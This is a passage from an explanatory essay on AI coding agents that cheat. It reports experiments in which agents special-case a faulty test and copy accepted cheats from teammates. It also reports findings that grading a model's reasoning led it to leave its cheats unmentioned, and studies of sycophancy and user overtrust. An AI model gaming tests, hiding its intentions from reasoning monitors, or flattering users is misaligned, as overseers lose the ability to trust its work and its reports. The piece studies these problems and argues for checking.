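Small cheats can also spread and become a larger problem. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often labeled to show whether the system had accepted or rejected each piece.

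| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

*The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.*

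Agents sometimes cheated without a teammate's example. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 30 of 68 agents who worked alone and were told in a single sentence that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, and some agents said so in their reasoning ("past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable"). But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that can't be passed honestly, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

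The habit of cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted cheat had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

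Warnings helped if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but this result doesn't extend to every Claude model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents. According to Vaid, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault.

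The copied cheats were no more harmful than the originals, so these experiments show cheating becoming more common but not more serious. But the spread alone makes checking more worthwhile. The invented figure of 600 minutes lost was for an unnoticed fake that harms one piece of work. If a team's agents read each other's code, one fake that gets past a weak test can produce dozens more, and the first check becomes worth far more than the 12 minutes it takes.

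### When training hides the shortcut

A developer that sees small cheats in training will want to punish them, but OpenAI's experiment with a monitor showed that a model can respond by keeping its plans out of its written reasoning. Google has estimated the size of this effect from an existing small training run in which the grader had access to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

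Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of the cheats, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that didn't grade the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so grading the reasoning very probably caused the change.

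Users lose a quick check when agents cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Suppose a firm can scan an agent's reasoning in 2 minutes and catch every cheat the agent mentions. With the figures used earlier and a cheating rate of 4.1 per cent, the firm would gain about 24 minutes a task if 11.2 per cent of cheats went unmentioned. If 36.4 per cent did, it would gain about 18 minutes, barely more than the 17 it would gain by checking every result in full. The firm might also not notice the rise in unmentioned cheats, because its scans would find fewer cheats.

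### The opposite worry

Many researchers think the greater danger is that people trust AI too much. Even people who doubt its output don't always check it. In the Sonar survey, almost every developer had doubts about AI-generated code, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project.

In two experiments, people misjudged how AI affected their programming. Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools in both experiments are now badly out of date, and current ones may well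 save time. The misjudgement is the more lasting finding, because people who can't tell whether a tool has saved them time are unlikely to know how much harm its mistakes do.

Flattery makes a model's praise worthless, and it can also make users less inclined to question the model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more.

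On the invented time estimates, too much trust wastes more time than too little. A user who needlessly checks an honest model loses 12 minutes a task. One who fails to check a model that fakes 4.1 per cent of its results loses about 13 minutes a task compared with a careful user, and at 50.9 per cent the loss is nearly five hours. Both users make their mistake because they do not know how often their model fakes results. General advice to trust AI more or less will help one of them and harm the other.

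Too much trust can also affect later models. A user who doesn't notice that a result is faked may give it a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on those ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, the next model earns reward for faking success convincingly enough that nobody checks.
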